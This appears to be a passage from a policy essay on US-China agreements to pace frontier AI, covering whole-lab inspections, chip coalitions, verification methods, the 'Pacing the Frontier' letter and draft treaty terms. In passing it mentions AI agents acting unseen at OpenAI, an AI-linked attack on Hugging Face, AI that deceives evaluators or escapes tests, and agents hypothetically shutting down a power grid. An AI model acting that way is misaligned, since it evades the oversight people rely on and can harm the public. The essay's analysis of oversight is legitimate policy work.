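A country could also cheat openly. The draft lets countries keep their chips, so one that expelled the inspectors could quickly start a banned training run. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which might mean a cheat needed ten years or more to rebuild, but they kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. The halt therefore depends on other countries responding fast, and a council that needs consensus can't order a response if the cheat is one of its two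 members. Each country would have to act on its own intelligence, which the draft protects for this reason.

### Auditors inside each other's companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a simpler way to check limits, which it calls "whole-lab inspection". Each country would send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies to work beside the staff, question them and examine the hardware. The inspectors could read, but not change, internal messages, code, work logs and records of how the company uses its chips.

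AI companies already keep most of these records, and the inspectors could use AI to search them. They could start with the jobs that use the most chips and check whether AI systems were running research by themselves. They could also enforce a limit on how long AI agents may work alone, or stop them from starting training runs. After each round of training, the inspectors could measure how much a model had improved and forbid its use if the improvement was too large.

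To find hidden projects, the two governments would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips the companies had declared, and check satellite images and electricity use. These checks would work better for new chips than for those already smuggled into China.

A banned training run inside a known data centre would be hard to hide because it uses so many chips. Inspectors would have more trouble catching subtler violations. In July 2026, OpenAI took days to discover what its own agents were doing, and visiting inspectors would have no better records than OpenAI had. They would also have to decide which experiments count as safety research, since the same work can make a model safer and more capable.

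The biggest objection to inspections is that they would expose company secrets. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors would reveal little new, because spies can already steal most of what AI companies know. This seems to understate the risk. Anthropic doesn't show the design of its models even to METR, a friendly American nonprofit, and inspections would show it to Chinese officials. If China expelled the American inspectors after a year, it would keep everything its own inspectors had learned. The United States would lose more from this because it has more to copy. The two countries could reduce the risk by granting access in stages, starting with records of chip use.

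If either country refuses or ends inspections, AI Frontiers suggests that the other could fall back on export controls and sabotage, though both have problems. But if China never joins, the plan keeps more of its value than a halt does. Government inspectors inside American companies would still make accidents there less likely and would gain experience that a later agreement would need.

China would have to change its own practice too. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* quotes the technology analyst Poe Zhao, who says Chinese regulators can already examine training data and algorithms, but no rule gives an outside evaluator a continuing role inside a company. China's latest safety framework is only guidance, but it covers AI that improves itself, deceives its evaluators or escapes from tests. This suggests that Chinese officials would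 understand what the inspectors were looking for.

### A coalition that doesn't wait for everybody

An agreement doesn't need to include every country. MIRI describes a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and the cloud services that rent them out. Members would limit their own AI and keep chips away from everyone else. A country that joined could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes and get help paying for monitoring. A country that stayed out could face trade restrictions, and if it tried to build superintelligence, it could also face cyberattacks or have its hardware seized.

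The chip supply chain gives the plan a strong basis. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the best chips, and three companies dominate the market for the fast memory those chips use. A country outside the coalition also couldn't easily replace its chips as they wore out. Researchers are harder to control. If a few of the best moved to such a country, they could help it considerably, so members would forbid their citizens to do banned research anywhere.

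This could plausibly restrain a small or medium-sized country, but MIRI assumes that China is a member. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a country that has many good researchers, makes some of its own chips and can retaliate by withholding minerals. MIRI's historical examples aren't very encouraging either. Severe sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and the countries that sabotaged Iran's programme weren't attacking a nuclear power.

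A coalition without China could still slow China down. IFP thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could give the United States well over 100 times China's compute. By the earlier rough rule that each doubling of the ratio adds 3.25 months, a hundredfold advantage would give a lead of about 22 months if China couldn't copy American models. IFP's own best case is a lead of a little over two years. The coalition could use all of that time for a halt, but China would have caught up by the end of it.

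Better training methods would also weaken the coalition's control. Suppose a dangerous ability needs 100 times as much compute as an outsider has. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the outsider will have enough in just over four years. IFP thinks the fall may now be at least tenfold a year, which would shorten that to two years or less.

Anthropic wants democracies to use their compute to stay ahead and shape the rules for AI, which is less ambitious than a halt. Together, they could make safety standards a condition of access to their chips, and make it harder for companies to move risky work to a country with weaker rules. These aims are worthwhile and don't depend on China.

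A coalition could also try to pressure China into joining. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. The claim about Beijing seems right, and it is a serious problem for any plan that freezes the American lead. Threatening trade is risky, because Chinese controls on minerals helped make the United States back down in 2025.

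### Is verification ready?

Verification means the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping to agreed limits. Ideally, they would show that a data centre is obeying the rules without revealing anything else. IFP describes four candidates:

- Meters that record something simple, such as a data centre's power use, from which inspectors can infer what kind of work the chips are doing.
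- Secure parts built into chips that can prove limited facts about how somebody has used them.
- Spot checks, in which a computer repeats a small sample of the work to see whether the results match what the owner declared.
- AI inspectors that read secret information, report only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then wipe their memory.

None of these methods is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. A government can tamper with equipment in its own buildings, for example by extracting secret keys from a chip or using a laser to change the data on it. The AI inspector would also require both countries to trust an AI system to behave well, even though the agreement exists because AI systems might behave badly.

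AI Frontiers argues that none of this technology is necessary because human inspectors can already do the job. IFP accepts that a deal today could probably rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. The two mainly disagree about whether governments would tolerate such intrusive methods. IFP expects better tools to allow narrower agreements that ban only the most dangerous work. It warns that without those tools, pacing AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

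More research won't settle the matter completely. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much spying it feared, not a scientific finding. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

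The same article warns that progress on one part of the problem can make another worse. For instance, better AI analysis of inspection data would catch more violations but also reveal more secrets. The article also points out that a country has no reason to accept monitoring if it expects its lead to become permanent. Trump's comments about the race come close to expressing that expectation.

In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) brought together American, Chinese and other researchers to examine verification methods based on human oversight, technical proofs and monitored infrastructure. They found that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. A shared list of unsolved problems is a modest result, but each government is more likely to trust a method that its own experts helped to develop.

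### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of the AI companies have asked for this preparation. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, they published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that automated research might speed up AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the letter as a request for help building the tools to slow AI if that ever became necessary.

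The open letter reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* asks the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". Many people have misread this as a call to slow down immediately, but the letter doesn't say what the tools are or when anyone should use them. That vagueness probably helped it attract signatures from people who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary.

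More than 1,300 people eventually signed the letter, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. An early count found that about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, including nearly 10 per cent at Anthropic but only about 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. The letter is good evidence that many senior people are worried, but it doesn't show what most employees think.

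MIRI's Nate Soares thought the letter understated the danger, and doubted that security measures or oversight could contain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's support for a conditional pause as part of a company strategy that also includes defence work and lobbying. Chinese officials may be equally suspicious of a letter whose largest group of signatories works at Anthropic.

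### Which preparations are useful anyway

IFP's report responds to the letter's request by proposing specific preparations. Some are useful whether or not a deal follows, others mainly if one does.

| Preparation | Use without a deal | Use in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on foreign compute | Measures the lead and exposes smuggling | Finds undeclared data centres |
| A record of who holds American chips | Helps to enforce export rules | Gives inspectors a list to start from |
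| An incident channel | Keeps an accident from looking like an attack | Handles suspected violations |
| Verification research and test clusters | Could let companies check one another's promises | Lets inspectors see less and still be confident |
| A fully verifiable data centre | Little, unless it also serves as a secure site | Shows whether the methods work together at a bearable cost |
| Draft terms | Very little | Saves time when both governments are ready |

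The case for preparing without an agreement is strongest for intelligence gathering. A government needs to know how much compute its rival has to judge how far it can slow down, and IFP wants American agencies to estimate this by combining satellite images, spying and chip sales records. The main drawback is that a list of Chinese data centres could also be used to choose targets, so Beijing may see the work as preparation for sabotage.

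Trump and Xi have already agreed to an incident channel, so what remains is to decide who answers it and what counts as an incident. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that earlier hotlines between the two countries have a mixed record. Regular drills would show whether this one works before a real incident.

Verification research is less certain to be useful, but it is inexpensive. IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and charities, led partly by CAISI, to build test clusters and run competitions. In one competition, teams would get small clusters of real chips and sign mock agreements with each other. They would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. A good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, around a thousandth of the price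 of a one-gigawatt AI data centre.

The research might also be useful domestically. IFP suggests that companies could use it to prove to each other that they haven't trained their models on dangerous virology data. Each company might accept a safety rule like that if it knew its competitors were following it too. The verifiable data centre is harder to justify by its domestic uses. It would make sense to build the parts first, let intelligence agencies try to defeat them, and pay for a whole data centre only if the parts withstand those attempts.

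Project Vela is a precedent for starting early on such tools. The Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA, ran it to develop ways of checking that the Soviet Union was keeping to the 1963 test ban. IFP wants the agency, now called DARPA, to do something similar for AI.

### Terms worth drafting now

A draft agreement can be less drastic than MIRI's. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, a harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would limit how fast AI can improve itself. MIRI also proposes to start with transparency and build up to its halt in stages. Having several drafts ready would help negotiators, because nobody knows how much the two governments will accept.

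The two governments could begin by defining a genuine security threat. In a late August post that many people read as Beijing's conditions for the September talks, China's state broadcaster called for distinguishing such threats from technological competition. It also wanted the United States to show that any rules bound its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks a narrow shared definition of a genuine threat is a sensible place to start. The second condition gives Washington another reason to turn its voluntary promises into law, which would be useful even if the talks produced no agreement.

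The Center also proposes that both countries publish their research on controlling AI. It thinks publishing could help the United States even if China published nothing, which makes this an unusually safe offer to include in a draft agreement.

### Would a crisis open the way?

Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Scher and colleagues believe leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. According to AI Frontiers, a serious shock could quickly create the political will. It cites the end of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into military bases to count warheads.

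The evidence so far is mixed. The July attack on Hugging Face was followed by the employees' letter and public support for pacing from the heads of several companies. Within about two months, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up an incident channel, but neither government limited what its companies may build. Similarly, the test-ban talks took place only months after the Cuban missile crisis brought the world close to nuclear war, yet the United States and the Soviet Union agreed only to the part of the ban that needed no on-site inspectors.

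A crisis could also make things worse. If an American company's AI agents shut down a Chinese power grid, Beijing might demand limits on AI, or it might retaliate. Frightened politicians might adopt a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres, which IFP fears would stop useful work as well as dangerous work.

Any deal made in a hurry would have to rely on methods that already worked. IFP expects intelligence agencies would do much of the checking if an agreement came before the new technology was ready. A hurried deal would also need trained inspectors, a list of the largest data centres, and a few pages of draft text that both governments' lawyers had already read. Of the preparations that mainly serve a deal, these are the cheapest and quickest, so they should come before work on more sophisticated chips.
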